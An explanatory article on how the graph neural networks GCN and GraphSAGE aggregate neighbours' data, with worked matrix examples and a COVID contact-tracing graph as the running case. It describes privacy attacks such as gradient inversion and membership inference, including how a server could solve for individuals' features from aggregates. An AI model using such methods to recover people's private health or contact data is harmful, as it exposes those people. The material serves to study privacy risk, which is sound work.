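# GCN, GraphSAGE and GAT: how three graph neural networks combine neighbours' data, and what their gradients and outputs reveal

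## Graphs, message passing and the places where data can leak

A graph is a set of nodes, some of which are joined in pairs by edges. For example, the nodes can be people joined by friendships, or papers joined by citations. A graph neural network (GNN) is a machine-learning model for graph data. An ordinary model predicts something about a person from that person's own record, while a GNN also uses the records of the people connected to them. Three standard designs, GCN (graph convolutional network), GraphSAGE and GAT (graph attention network), differ mainly in their *aggregation rule*, the formula that combines the data of a node's neighbourhood into one vector. GCN gives each neighbour a fixed weight, GraphSAGE takes a random sample of neighbours and keeps the node's own data separate from theirs, and GAT learns how much weight to give each neighbour. The choice of rule may affect what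 leaks from a model trained on private data.

### A graph of private data

Between January and July 2020, health workers in a province of eastern China traced 14,814 close contacts of 827 people infected with the COVID-19 virus. In *Personalized risk score prediction and testing policy adaptations*, Wu, Feng and colleagues (2025) turned the records into a graph with 15,641 nodes, one for each person, and 15,246 edges between people who had been in contact. Every node has *node features*, a vector of numbers that describes one person. Here the features were age, gender and some facts about the person's contacts, such as how many had the virus and the age of the oldest infected one. A node can also have a *label*, the fact to predict, which here is the result of a coronavirus test. Test kits were short early on, so 5,946 contacts had no label, and the researchers trained a GCN to estimate the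 risk that a contact was infected.

Nearly everything in such a graph is private. The label is a medical result, the features describe a person (and, in this case, that person's contacts), and an edge records who spent time with whom. Removing the names gives limited protection. Creţu, Monti and colleagues (2022), in *Interaction data are identifiable even across long periods of time*, tried to identify people in the pseudonymous phone records of 43,606 subscribers. Given one later week of calls and texts from the target and the target's contacts, a GNN with attention weights identified the right person 52% of the time. With only the target's own calls and texts, the figure was 15%. On Bluetooth proximity data from more than 500 people, similar to what contact-tracing apps collect, the target's direct contacts were enough for identification in 26% of cases. So an attacker who recovers a graph's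 edges without any names may still have recovered personal information.

Stacking all the feature vectors, one row for each node, gives the matrix X. The edges go into the *adjacency matrix* A, a table with a 1 wherever an edge joins two nodes and a 0 elsewhere. Take a graph of three people, small enough to work through by hand. Edges join node 1 to node 2 and node 1 to node 3, but nodes 2 and 3 have never met. Their features are

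- x1 = (1, 0)
- x2 = (0, 1)
- x3 = (2, 1)

and the rows of A are (0, 1, 1), (1, 0, 0) and (1, 0, 0). The same three nodes will serve wherever a rule needs working out in numbers.

### What one layer does

GCN, GraphSAGE and GAT all work by *message passing*. Each layer gives every node a new representation, which it computes from the node's old representation and those of its neighbours. At the start, a node's representation is simply its feature vector. A layer then takes two steps:

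```
aggregate:   z_v  = AGGREGATE( h_v , { h_u : u in N(v) } )
transform:   h'_v = σ( z_v W )
```

Here v is a node, N(v) is the set of its neighbours, h_v is its current representation and h'_v is its next one. The aggregation rule combines the neighbourhood's vectors, however many there are, into a single vector z_v, the *aggregate*. The second step multiplies the aggregate by W, a matrix of trainable weights shared by all nodes, then applies a nonlinear function σ, often ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

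Khosla (2026), in *Impact of Graph Structure on Membership-Inference Risk for Graph Neural Networks*, splits the layer this way. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *How Powerful Are Graph Neural Networks?*, instead aggregate the neighbours alone and then combine the result with the node's own representation. Both descriptions cover all three models, but only the second shows whether a rule blends the node's own vector into the aggregate, as GCN does, or keeps it separate from the neighbours' average, as GraphSAGE does. The difference matters to an attacker, who must separate the vectors in a blend before it reveals any one person's data.

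Xu and colleagues state that after k layers, a node's representation captures its surroundings out to k edges. In the three-node graph, the first layer mixes x2 and x3 into the new representation of node 1. Node 2's only neighbour is node 1, so after one layer its representation contains nothing from node 3. In the second layer, node 2 aggregates node 1's new representation, which already contains x3. The prediction for node 2 then depends on node 3's features, although no edge connects the two nodes.

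Wu and colleagues used two layers, so their estimate for one contact drew on data about the contacts of that person's contacts. A leak from the estimate, or from the training step behind it, may therefore reveal data about people two edges away.

### Predictions and training

In *node classification*, the model predicts a label for each node. Softmax turns the node's final vector into a *posterior*, a list of class probabilities that add up to one. In *graph classification*, the model predicts a single label for a whole graph, such as whether a molecule is toxic. This takes an extra *readout* step, which pools the final vectors of all the nodes, for instance by adding them up, and the model predicts from the result.

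Training needs a *loss*, a number that grows as the predictions on labelled examples get worse. The *gradient* is the set of derivatives of that loss with respect to the model's weights. Each entry shows how the loss responds to a small change in one weight, and so which way to move that weight. Because the gradient is computed from the training data, it can contain information about that data.

There are also two ways to hold back test data when training a GNN. In *transductive* training, the model has the whole graph, including every feature vector and edge, but only some of the labels. Wu and colleagues used this method, feeding the full graph into every training step and computing the loss only on people with a label. An untested person's features still entered their neighbours' aggregates and so influenced the weights. In *inductive* training, the test nodes and all their edges are left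 out until training is over.

Khosla uses the inductive setting to study *membership inference*, the attempt to decide whether a given node was in the training set, because membership is clearly defined there. In transductive training, the model may use a person's features but not their label, which makes it unclear whether that person counts as a member.

### What a server receives: gradients

Suppose several health authorities, each with its own contact graph, want to train one model but are not allowed to pool their records. *Federated learning* is designed for this. *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) introduced the term for a scheme in which a central server coordinates many *clients* (phones and tablets in the paper) that keep their data to themselves. In each round, the server sends out the current weights,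 and each client computes the gradient of the loss on its own data and sends it back. The server averages the gradients, giving more weight to clients with more data, and moves the weights a small step against the average. Clients can also take several steps before returning the new weights. If they take only one, returning the weights is equivalent to returning the gradient, because the server knows the old weights and the step size and can calculate the gradient from them.

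The raw data are never sent, but values computed from them are. McMahan and colleagues themselves noted this risk in a footnote. If a model's input is a list of the words in a text, the non-zero entries of the gradient reveal exactly which words the user entered. They expected that recovering data from the sum of many gradients from a dense network would be harder, but still possible.

*GraphDLG* (Wei, Gong and colleagues, 2026) sorts federated graph learning by whether each client holds a set of whole graphs, a piece of a larger graph, or data at the level of single nodes. The usual attacker is an *honest-but-curious server*, which follows the protocol but tries to infer clients' data from what it receives. *GraphDLG* assumes an eavesdropper between server and client, who has the same material, namely the client's gradients and the model's weights in every round. The eavesdropper also has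 a collection of other graphs, either their own (the attacker may be another client) or public ones. The weights allow *gradient inversion*, the reconstruction of training data from gradients. In its basic form, the attacker makes up some data, computes the gradient those data would have produced, and adjusts them until that gradient matches the client's.

What an attacker tries to recover depends on what it already knows. *Gradient Inversion Attack on Graph Neural Networks* (Sinha, Liu and colleagues, 2024) starts with a server that has the gradient for one *target node*, the node whose prediction the model is computing, and tries to recover the features of that node and its neighbours. In a second setting, the server has a separate gradient for every node in a patch of the graph. It may know the features and try to recover the edges, know the edges and try to recover the features, or know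 neither and try to recover both. Having separate gradients favours the attacker, since clients normally average gradients over a batch of nodes before sending them. The same three cases arise in graph classification, but the attacker has less information because a graph with one label yields one gradient. The label can also be a target, but Sinha and colleagues assume it is known because earlier work had shown how to infer it from the gradient.

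### What a user receives: posteriors

Someone can query a finished model by submitting a node, perhaps with its edges, and getting back a posterior. An attacker who can do only this has *black-box* access. An attacker with *white-box* access also has the trained weights and can run the model on any graph. *Beyond Homophily* (Zhou, Han and colleagues, 2026), a study of edge recovery, adds that organisations sometimes pass a model's hidden-layer representations to other services, for recommendation or debugging, and that these give the attacker more information.

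Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on Privacy in Graph Neural Networks*, sort attacks by target: the model itself, the graph's structure, hidden features and membership. *Model extraction*, the first of these, copies a model and need not reveal anyone's data. *Auditing Privacy Risks in LLM-Enhanced Graph Neural Networks* (2026) adds labels to the targets. The attacks on data look like this:

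| Attack | What the attacker wants | What they typically start from |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Membership inference | Whether a person was in the training set | The person's features and some or all of their edges |
| Link stealing | Whether an edge joins two people | Both people's posteriors, sometimes with features or part of the graph |
| Attribute inference | A feature the attacker lacks | The person's other features |
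| Label inference | A person's label | Often the labels of the person's neighbours |

Membership in a training set can be sensitive. *Membership Inference Attack on Graph Neural Networks* (Olatunji, Nejdl and Khosla, 2021) gives the example of a researcher who has a list of COVID-19 patients and trains a GNN on the friendships among them. Even if the features don't mention the disease, anyone who learns that a person was in the training set learns that they were infected. The same study was also the first to examine whether this risk depends on the aggregation rule.

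A GNN aggregates neighbours' data when it answers a query as well as when it trains. Khosla points out that a single trained model can therefore return quite different posteriors for the same person, depending on which edges come with the query. In contact tracing, an attacker might know the wider population but not which contacts the investigators followed up. Their query would then put the person in a neighbourhood that was not in the training data.

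An attacker who knows the labels of a person's neighbours can guess that person's label by majority vote, without querying the model. This works well where the graph has *homophily*, the tendency of joined nodes to share labels and features. By Khosla's count, 83% of a paper's neighbours in the citation network Cora share its label on average, against 25% for the Wikipedia pages in a network named Chameleon. Successful label inference therefore shows that the model leaks labels only if its outputs let the attacker do better than the vote. Olatunji, Hizber and colleagues (2023), in *Does Black-box Attribute Inference Attacks on Graph Neural Networks Constitute Privacy Risk?*, similarly found that black-box access generally revealed little more about hidden features than ordinary methods of filling in missing values.

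### How to score an attack

An attack on edges or membership usually gives each candidate a score, with higher scores meaning more likely. The standard measure of such scores is the *AUC* (area under the curve), the chance that a randomly chosen true case scores above a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect attack gives 1. AUC also applies to ordinary predictions. The GCN of Wu and colleagues had a mean AUC of 0.84, so it gave an infected contact a higher risk score than an uninfected one about 84% of the time. Logistic regression, which ignores the graph, reached 0.73.

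Accuracy is misleading when one class is much more common than the other. *COVID-19 infection inference with graph neural networks* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2023) used contact data from the Korean city of Incheon to predict which patients would go on to infect others. In one of its tests, logistic regression had an accuracy of about 92% and an AUC of 0.49. These scores match those of a model that puts everybody in the larger class.

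The imbalance is far greater for edges. The Chinese contact graph has about 122 million possible pairs and 15,246 edges, so an attacker who always answers "no edge" is right 99.99% of the time without finding a single edge. This failure shows up in the AUC, but the AUC can still be high when most of the claimed edges are false. An attack that found every real edge in this graph and wrongly flagged 1% of the other pairs would have an AUC of at least 0.99, yet it would claim some 1.2 million false edges along with the 15,246 real ones. Sinha and colleagues report precision, the share of claimed edges that are real, alongside the AUC.

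For recovered features the measure is a distance. If x is the true feature vector and x̂ the attacker's reconstruction, the *relative reconstruction error* is

```
error = ‖x − x̂‖ / ‖x‖
```

where the bars stand for the length of a vector. If the truth is (3, 4) and the attacker comes up with (3, 3), the difference has length 1, the truth has length 5, and the error is 0.2. Zero means an exact copy. An attacker who answers with all zeros scores exactly 1, so an error around 1 or above is no better than handing in a blank sheet. Sinha and colleagues, who call this measure RNMSE, give the lowest error among the nodes they attacked as well as the mean, and the lowest is worth reading first: a poor average can hide one person whose features came out almost exactly.

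## How GCN combines neighbours with fixed weights

*Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks* (Kipf and Welling, 2016) introduced GCN for graphs where few nodes have labels, such as a citation network where one paper in twenty has a subject label. The edges alone determine how much each neighbour counts, so training never changes the neighbours' weights.

### The rule

Simply adding up the neighbours' vectors would leave out the node's own data, and nodes with many neighbours would get enormous sums. GCN avoids the omission by adding a *self-loop* to every node, an edge from the node to itself. To control the size of the sums, it divides each vector by a number that depends on the degrees at both ends of the edge. A node's *degree* d is its number of edges, and here the count includes the self-loop. For one node i, a layer computes

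```
z_i  = Σ_j  h_j / √(d_i d_j)       (j runs over node i and its neighbours)
h'_i = σ( z_i W )
```

The same rule for all nodes at once is

```
H' = σ( Â H W ),    where  Â = D̃^(-1/2) Ã D̃^(-1/2)
```

Each row of H is one node's representation, so in the first layer H equals X. Ã is the adjacency matrix with 1s on the diagonal for the self-loops, and D̃ is the diagonal matrix of degrees. Entry (i, j) of Â is 1/√(d_i d_j) if an edge joins i and j, and 0 otherwise.

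In the three-node graph, node 1 has degree 3 and nodes 2 and 3 have degree 2. This gives

```
      0.333  0.408  0.408
Â  =  0.408  0.500  0
      0.408  0      0.500
```

Node 1's aggregate is therefore 0.333 × (1, 0) + 0.408 × (0, 1) + 0.408 × (2, 1), or about (1.15, 0.82). Node 2 gets (0.41, 0.50) and node 3 gets (1.41, 0.50). Suppose training has produced a W with rows (1, −1) and (0, 1). Multiplying node 1's aggregate by W gives (1.15, −0.33), and applying ReLU gives node 1's new representation, (1.15, 0).

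The aggregate is not quite an average, because the weights in a row need not add up to one. Node 1's add up to 1.15 and node 2's to 0.91. A neighbour with many contacts counts for less. If node 1 met a fourth person, its weight in node 2's aggregate would drop from 0.408 to 0.354, even though node 2 had met nobody new.

### Where the rule came from

The word "convolutional" comes from signal processing, where a filter splits a signal into frequencies, strengthens some and weakens others. On a graph, a signal is one number per node. Its frequencies are the eigenvectors (vectors that a matrix only rescales) of the normalised Laplacian, L = I − D^(-1/2) A D^(-1/2), where I is the identity matrix and D holds the degrees without self-loops. The low-frequency ones vary smoothly along edges. A spectral filter multiplies each frequency by its own trainable number, so it needs as many numbers as there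 are nodes. It also needs all the eigenvectors, which may take too much computation on a large graph.

Earlier researchers had avoided the eigenvectors by approximating the filter with a polynomial in L. A polynomial of order K involves only nodes up to K edges away. Kipf and Welling cut it down to order one and took the largest eigenvalue of L to be about 2. For a signal x, this leaves

```
θ0 x − θ1 D^(-1/2) A D^(-1/2) x
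```

with one trainable number for the node's own value and another for its neighbours'. To save parameters, they then used a single number θ for both:

```
θ ( I + D^(-1/2) A D^(-1/2) ) x
```

The eigenvalues of the matrix in brackets lie between 0 and 2, so applying it layer after layer can make values explode or vanish. Kipf and Welling's *renormalization trick* addresses this by adding the self-loops before normalising. The matrix in brackets then becomes Â, whose largest eigenvalue is 1. When each node has several features, the matrix W replaces the number θ.

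Using one number for both parts is the step that matters for privacy, because it is why a single W multiplies both a node's own data and its neighbours' data. Kipf and Welling also tested separate weights, which got 80.0% of test papers right on Cora, against 81.5% for the final rule, so merging the weights did not reduce accuracy there. They listed the equal treatment of self-loops and edges as a limiting assumption, and suggested that a model could instead learn how much a self-loop should count.

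### What an attacker can work out

Sinha and colleagues show that a server holding the gradient for one target node can calculate that node's aggregate exactly. Suppose a server has learned that node 1's aggregate is (1.15, 0.82). It knows these two numbers, but the three people have two features each, which makes six unknowns. Swapping x2 and x3 leaves the aggregate unchanged, and so does giving both of them the features (1, 1). The aggregate would also be the same if both contacts had only zeros and x1 were (3.45, 2.45). The server can choose any x1 and x2 and solve for an x3 that fits.

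The rest of the layer doesn't help to tell these cases apart, since W multiplies only the finished sum. But an attacker who knows that all features are whole numbers and has the aggregate to high precision can conclude that x1 = (1, 0) and x2 + x3 = (2, 2), because 1/3 is rational and 1/√6 is irrational. This reveals node 1's own data, but not how the total divides between the two contacts.

An attacker with the aggregates of all three nodes is much better off. The weights depend only on degrees, so anyone who knows all the edges can write down Â without seeing the trained model. Each feature then gives three equations in three unknowns. For node 1 the solution is

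```
x1 = 3 × ( 0.816 × (z2 + z3) − z1 ) = (1, 0)
```

and the other two people's features follow. An attacker who knows only part of a graph is less sure of the weights, because people at its border may have further contacts that change their degrees.

The equations have a unique solution only if Â is invertible. If nodes 2 and 3 meet, every degree becomes 3, every entry of Â becomes 1/3, and all three aggregates equal (1, 0.67). The attacker then learns only the sum of the three people's features. A matrix with no inverse, like this one, is called *singular*. Â is singular whenever two people have met each other and otherwise have exactly the same contacts, as members of a household might, because their rows are identical. It can also be singular without such a pair, for example when five people form a chain in which each has met only their immediate neighbours.

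*Quantum Graph Convolutional Networks* (2026) proves that normalising Ã to get Â does not change its *rank* (number of independent rows), so the edges alone decide whether Â is singular. It also proves that if no row of Ã has more than s ones, the rank for a graph with N nodes is at least N/s. In the triangle this is 3/3 = 1, which is the actual rank. If nobody has more than four contacts, each row has at most five ones, counting the self-loop, so the rank is at least a fifth of the number of people. A singular matrix therefore limits an attacker but does not necessarily stop them. In *GRAIN*, Drencheva, Petrov and colleagues (2025) still recovered most feature vectors from the gradients of GCNs when the matrix was far from full rank.

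### The original experiment

Kipf and Welling tested a two-layer GCN on three citation networks and on NELL, a graph of facts about entities. In the citation networks, each paper's features record which words it contains, and the label is its subject. Training was transductive and used 20 labelled papers per subject. On NELL, the model had one labelled example for each of 210 classes. The results below are percentages of 1,000 test nodes classified correctly.

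| Dataset | Nodes | Share of nodes with training labels | GCN | Best earlier method | Same network without the graph |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Citeseer | 3,327 | 3.6% | 70.3 | 69.1 | 46.5 |
| Cora | 2,708 | 5.2% | 81.5 | 75.7 | 55.1 |
| Pubmed | 19,717 | 0.3% | 79.0 | 77.2 | 71.4 |
| NELL | 65,755 | 0.1% | 66.0 | 61.9 | not tested |

GCN was between one and six percentage points more accurate than earlier methods. Removing the graph lowered accuracy by about 25 points on Cora and Citeseer. On ten random choices of labelled examples, accuracy on the citation datasets fell by at most 2.4 points, but accuracy on NELL dropped to 58.4%, so the main NELL result was partly due to a favourable split.

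Li, Han and Wu (2018), in *Deeper Insights into Graph Convolutional Networks for Semi-Supervised Learning*, tested how much of the gain comes from a single aggregation. With one layer on Cora, a network without the graph reached 53% accuracy and a GCN reached 71%. With two layers, they reached 56% and 80%. Kipf and Welling's results are now a decade old, but their rule still performs well. Luo, Shi and Wu (2024), in *Classic GNNs are Strong Baselines*, retuned GCN, GAT and GraphSAGE and found that they matched or beat graph transformers, a newer and more elaborate family, on 17 of 18 datasets.

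### Over-smoothing

Li and colleagues attribute GCN's success to smoothing. Each aggregation pulls a node's vector towards its neighbours' vectors, which makes nodes of the same class easier to group in a graph with homophily. Too many aggregations make all nodes' vectors alike, even across classes, a problem called *over-smoothing*. They illustrated it with untrained GCNs on a network of 34 karate club members who fall into two groups. The groups were fairly well separated after two layers but mixed from the third layer on.

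In the three-node graph, nodes 2 and 3 start out 2 apart in their first feature. Each aggregation halves the gap, so after ten it is about 0.002. If aggregation continues without W or ReLU, node 1 settles at (1.13, 0.70) and the other two nodes at (0.92, 0.57). All three vectors then point in the same direction, and their lengths are proportional to the square root of each node's degree. Li and colleagues proved that this happens in general within each connected part of a graph.

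*Graph Neural Networks Exponentially Lose Expressive Power for Node Classification* (Oono and Suzuki, 2019) extended the result to GCNs with trained weights and ReLU. Let s be the largest factor by which any layer's W can stretch a vector, and λ the largest absolute value among the eigenvalues of Â not equal to 1. After L layers, the distance between the representations and a state that records only node degrees and connected components is at most (sλ)^L times its initial value. If sλ is below 1, this distance shrinks exponentially with depth. In the three-node graph, λ is 1/2, so any weights with s below 2 lead to collapse. If s is below 1, the representations shrink to zero.

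Accuracy falls in deep GCNs. Kormann, Doerr and Lutzeyer (2026), in *Position*, trained GCNs on Cora and got 77.1% with two layers, 74.3% with four, 36.0% with eight and 31.9% with 16 or more. Researchers disagree about whether smoothing causes this. Park, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *The Oversmoothing Fallacy*, removed one step at a time from 128-layer models and measured how alike the nodes became. The representations converged about as fast without aggregation as in the full model, and far more slowly with aggregation alone. The full model's representations converged because multiplying by W and applying ReLU shrank every vector to almost nothing within a few layers, a known problem in ordinary deep networks too. Two standard remedies, letting a layer's input bypass it and rescaling the values at each layer, kept accuracy stable at depths of up to 1,024 layers.

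Park and colleagues also gave every node in a graph the same feature vector, making the representations perfectly smooth before training. GCN still reached at least 91.3% of its normal accuracy on all five datasets, while GAT and a network without the graph did not recover. This works because GCN's weights depend on node degree, so nodes with identical features can still get different aggregates. GCN's predictions can therefore depend heavily on the edges even when the features do not distinguish the nodes.

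Preventing the collapse does not make extra layers worthwhile on most of these datasets. Kormann and colleagues tested GCNII, a variant that feeds the original representation back in at every layer. With 64 layers it scored 76.3% on Cora, slightly below the plain two-layer GCN. They suspect that the information relevant to a label usually lies within a few edges of the node. However, Park and colleagues found that GCNs performed best at greater depth on three datasets, Squirrel, Chameleon and Ogbn-arxiv. Kipf and Welling got their best results with two or three layers, and Drencheva and colleagues attacked two-layer models in most of their experiments. Smoothing is far from complete after two aggregations, when the difference between nodes 2 and 3 is still a quarter of its original size.

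## How GraphSAGE samples neighbours and keeps a node's own features apart

Kipf and Welling trained GCN on fixed graphs, with every node and edge present from the start. Hamilton, Ying and Leskovec (2017), in *Inductive Representation Learning on Large Graphs*, introduced GraphSAGE (from "sample and aggregate") for graphs that keep growing, such as a forum that gains posts every minute. GraphSAGE samples neighbours, which makes large graphs practical to process. Keeping each node's own vector out of the average improved accuracy in their tests, but it leaves a person's data unblended inside the model when a node represents a person.

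### The algorithm

Each layer takes a node v through five steps:

1. Draw a fixed number of v's neighbours uniformly at random.
2. Aggregate the drawn neighbours' vectors into one vector, m_v.
3. Concatenate v's own vector with m_v, that is, write the two end to end.
4. Multiply the result by the layer's weight matrix W and apply σ.
5. Divide the new vector by its length, so that every representation has length 1.

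If S(v) is the set of drawn neighbours, this is

```
m_v  = AGGREGATE( { h_u : u in S(v) } )
z_v  = ( h_v , m_v )
h'_v = σ( z_v W ),    then  h'_v ← h'_v / ‖h'_v‖
```

The aggregate z_v has two halves, the node's own vector h_v and the neighbours' vector m_v. If each has d numbers, z_v has 2d, so W needs 2d rows, whereas GCN's W has d.

### How many nodes one prediction touches

Without sampling, a two-layer model needs data from all of a node's neighbours and all of their neighbours. In the Reddit graph that Hamilton and colleagues used, a post had 492 neighbours on average. Since 492 × 492 is about 242,000 and the graph had only 232,965 posts, a single prediction could involve much of the graph, even allowing for overlap.

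Hamilton and colleagues drew 25 neighbours per node in the first layer and 10 in the second. Sampling starts from the target node and works outwards, so the second layer's draw comes first. It picks 10 immediate neighbours of the target, and the first layer's draw then picks 25 neighbours for each of those. That makes 250 nodes two edges away, and 261 nodes in all with the target. The paper's appendix implies this count, but it omits another 25 draws from the target's neighbours, which are needed to compute the target's own first-layer representation for use in the second layer. Including them brings the total to 286, or fewer if the same node is drawn more than once.

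The order of the two sample sizes can be confusing. *Scaling GNNs via Neighbor Sampling*, a tutorial for the widely used software library PyTorch Geometric, lists them from the target outwards, so the original setting becomes 10, 25. Someone who enters 25, 10 gets up to 25 immediate neighbours and 276 nodes in total. The tutorial advises against sampling more than two or three layers deep, because the total still grows exponentially with depth.

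Sampling changes little in a sparse graph. People in the Chinese contact graph had about two contacts each on average, so 25 draws would nearly always include both. In a dense graph, each training step leaves out most neighbours, but GraphSAGE draws a new sample every time. If a person has 100 contacts and the second layer draws 10, a given contact has a 10% chance of being drawn in one pass through the training data, and about a 65% chance over the ten passes that Hamilton and colleagues ran. Olatunji and colleagues suspect that noise from sampling is why their membership attack did worse against GraphSAGE on a larger, denser graph. Capping the draws also limits how many people's data enter one prediction, though a well-connected person's data can still enter many predictions.

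According to *Full-Graph vs. Mini-Batch Training* (2026), the model's performance on new data depends more on how many neighbours GraphSAGE samples per node than on how many target nodes each training step covers, and training takes more steps to converge with larger samples.

### The aggregators

Neighbours have no natural order, so a rule for step 2 should not depend on one. Hamilton and colleagues tried three:

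- The *mean* aggregator averages the drawn vectors entry by entry.
- The *LSTM* aggregator feeds them one at a time into a long short-term memory network, a model built for sequences such as sentences. Its output does depend on the order, so the researchers shuffled the neighbours at random.
- The *pooling* aggregator passes each vector through a small trainable network and then takes the largest value in each entry.

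They also tested a GCN-style variant, which drops the concatenation and averages the node together with its neighbours:

```
h'_v = σ( MEAN( h_v and the drawn neighbours' vectors ) W )
```

(The paper's description of this variant reads "does concatenate", but the formula makes clear that a "not" is missing.) For node 1 of the three-node graph, the average is (1, 0.67), compared with (1.15, 0.82) under GCN's own weights.

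### One matrix or two

Although step 4 uses a single matrix, its rows divide into two groups that never mix. Call the top d rows of W W2 and the bottom d rows W1. Entry k of the product z_v W is

```
Σ_a h_v[a] W[a,k]  +  Σ_a m_v[a] W[d+a,k]        (a = 1, …, d)
```

because the first d entries of z_v are h_v and the rest are m_v. The first sum is entry k of h_v W2, and the second is entry k of m_v W1. This holds for every k, so

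```
( h_v , m_v ) W  =  m_v W1 + h_v W2
```

Concatenating the neighbour mean m_v with the node's own vector h_v and multiplying by one matrix gives m_v W1 + h_v W2, where W1 and W2 are the two blocks of that matrix. If W1 and W2 were equal, the result would be (m_v + h_v) W1, and the two parts would blend as they do in GCN. When W1 and W2 are free to differ, each has its own gradient, so what a client sends to a server also keeps the two parts separate.

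Common libraries use the two-matrix form. In PyTorch Geometric's *torch_geometric.nn.conv.SAGEConv*, the layer is a matrix times the node's own vector plus another matrix times the neighbour mean (with the labels W1 and W2 swapped), and step 5 is off by default. DGL, another graph library, gives the concatenated formula in its documentation, but its code adds the outputs of two matrices. *GraphSAGE 代码解析(三)*, a 2018 blog post on the original code, lists two matrices there too, with an option to concatenate their outputs instead of adding them.

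An older PyTorch Geometric release, 1.4.3, is the exception. According to PyTorch Geometric's *Source code for torch_geometric.nn.conv.sage_conv*, its GraphSAGE layer averaged a node's features with its neighbours' and applied one matrix, unless the user switched concatenation on. An experiment run with those defaults therefore tested the GCN-style variant under the name GraphSAGE, and its results provide little evidence about the risks of keeping a node's own features apart.

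### The three-node graph again

With no sampling, node 1's own part is (1, 0) and its neighbour mean is the average of (0, 1) and (2, 1), which is (1, 1). Joining the two gives the aggregate (1, 0, 1, 1). Let W2 have the rows (1, −1) and (0, 1), as W did in the GCN example, and let W1 have the rows (1, 2) and (1, 3). Multiplying the own part by W2 gives (1, −1), multiplying the neighbour mean by W1 gives (2, 5), and their sum is (3, 4). ReLU leaves this unchanged, and dividing by its length, 5, gives (0.6, 0.8).

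If the layer draws only one neighbour, node 1 has two possible results, each with probability one half:

| Neighbours drawn | Aggregate | Sum of the two parts | New representation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nodes 2 and 3 | (1, 0, 1, 1) | (3, 4) | (0.60, 0.80) |
| Node 2 only | (1, 0, 0, 1) | (2, 2) | (0.71, 0.71) |
| Node 3 only | (1, 0, 2, 1) | (4, 6) | (0.55, 0.83) |

The two one-neighbour sums average to (3, 4), the same result as without sampling. But the final representations don't average to (0.60, 0.80), because dividing a vector by its length is not linear.

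An attacker who obtains the aggregate can read node 1's features directly from its first half, whereas GCN blends them with the neighbours' features. In the second half, smaller samples expose fewer neighbours but reveal more about each one. If the layer samples both of node 1's contacts, the attacker sees only their average, but if it samples one, the attacker sees an exact copy of that contact's features and nothing about the other in that step.

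If an edge connected nodes 2 and 3, all three GCN aggregates would be identical, but the first half of each node's GraphSAGE aggregate would still contain that node's own features. GraphSAGE keeps these original features separate only in the first layer. In the second, a node's "own" vector is its first-layer representation, which already contains data from its neighbours.

When a node has fewer neighbours than the layer samples, the original method draws with replacement, so node 1's 25 draws might pick node 2 eleven times and node 3 fourteen times. The first entry of the neighbour mean is typically off by about 0.2 from its true value of 1. PyTorch Geometric's sampler can instead take each neighbour once, which gives the exact mean.

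### Serving nodes the model has never seen

Training adjusts W and any weights inside the aggregator, which all nodes share. To represent a new node, the model therefore needs only that node's features and those of some neighbours. These features must be of the same kinds as in training, according to Stanford SNAP's project page, *GraphSAGE*. For example, a model trained last week could estimate the risk for a contact traced today.

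Earlier methods such as DeepWalk learned a separate vector for each node from random walks on the graph, so a new node meant more training. Hamilton and colleagues found DeepWalk 100 to 500 times slower than GraphSAGE on unseen nodes. DeepWalk's vectors for two separate graphs can also be rotated relative to each other, which makes a classifier trained on one graph useless on the other. Like GraphSAGE's weights, GCN's W isn't tied to particular nodes, and the GCN-style variant of GraphSAGE handled unseen nodes in the same experiments.

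GraphSAGE can also train without labels. The loss is then lower when nodes that occur near each other on short random walks have similar representations and randomly paired nodes have different ones. Hamilton and colleagues intended this for organisations that supply representations to other applications. Training this way makes the representations of connected nodes more similar, which would help anyone trying to steal edges from such a service.

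### The 2017 results

Hamilton and colleagues ran three tests, all on nodes absent from training. In the first, the model sorted 302,424 biology papers into six fields, training on papers from 2000 to 2004 and testing on those from 2005. In the second, it assigned Reddit posts from September 2014 to 50 communities, training on the first 20 days. The third used graphs of interacting proteins, one for each of 24 human tissues, and the model predicted the proteins' functions in two tissues it had not seen. The scores are micro-averaged F1, which combines precision with the share of true labels found, and which equals accuracy when every node has exactly one label. These are the results with labelled training data:

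| Method | Papers | Reddit | Proteins |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Features alone, no graph | 0.575 | 0.585 | 0.422 |
| DeepWalk plus features | 0.701 | 0.691 | not possible |
| GCN-style variant | 0.772 | 0.930 | 0.500 |
| GraphSAGE, mean | 0.820 | 0.950 | 0.598 |
| GraphSAGE, LSTM | 0.832 | 0.954 | 0.612 |
| GraphSAGE, pooling | 0.839 | 0.948 | 0.600 |

The GCN-style variant and the mean version differ only in whether they keep the node's own vector separate, so that separation explains the mean version's lead of 2 to 10 points. Kipf and Welling had found the opposite on Cora, where separate weights lowered accuracy by 1.5 points. Cora had only 140 labelled papers, and extra weights are easier to justify with many thousands. The more complex aggregators did little better than the mean, and the LSTM was about half as fast as pooling. A second layer improved accuracy by 10–15% on average.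 Further layers added at most 5% and made the model 10 to 100 times slower.

These gaps have not lasted. *Fixed Aggregation Features Can Rival GNNs* (2026) reprints the scores that Luo and colleagues obtained by retuning all three models. On each of eight graphs with homophily, GCN, GraphSAGE and GAT scored within 1.4 percentage points of each other. GCN scored highest on four of the graphs, and GraphSAGE and GAT on two each. On graphs like these, a developer who prefers one rule over another for privacy reasons gives up little accuracy.

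### What a mean cannot tell apart

Suppose the only feature is whether a contact is infected, written as 1 or 0. A person with one infected contact out of two has a neighbour mean of 0.5, and so does a person with ten out of twenty, though the second has probably run a greater risk. Adding up the features would give 1 and 10. The pooling aggregator distinguishes even fewer cases, because its maximum is the same for both people and would be the same if every contact were infected.

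Xu and colleagues showed that the mean of the neighbours' feature vectors can preserve the proportions of different vectors but not the number of neighbours, so it cannot distinguish a neighbourhood from one that contains every neighbour twice. A suitable transformation of the vectors before averaging ensures that neighbourhoods with different proportions have different means. Without that transformation, two neighbours with features (1, 1) would give node 1 the same mean as its actual neighbours, (0, 1) and (2, 1).

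Averaging loses a graph's structure entirely when all nodes have the same features, because every average equals that shared vector. Xu and colleagues tested this by classifying whole graphs built from Reddit data. Models that average scored 50% with two classes and 20% with five, no better than guessing, while a model that sums scored 92.4% and 57.5%. Supplying each node's degree as a feature raised the averaging model only to 71.2% and 41.3%. GCN's actual rule does not have quite this weakness, because its weights depend on degree.

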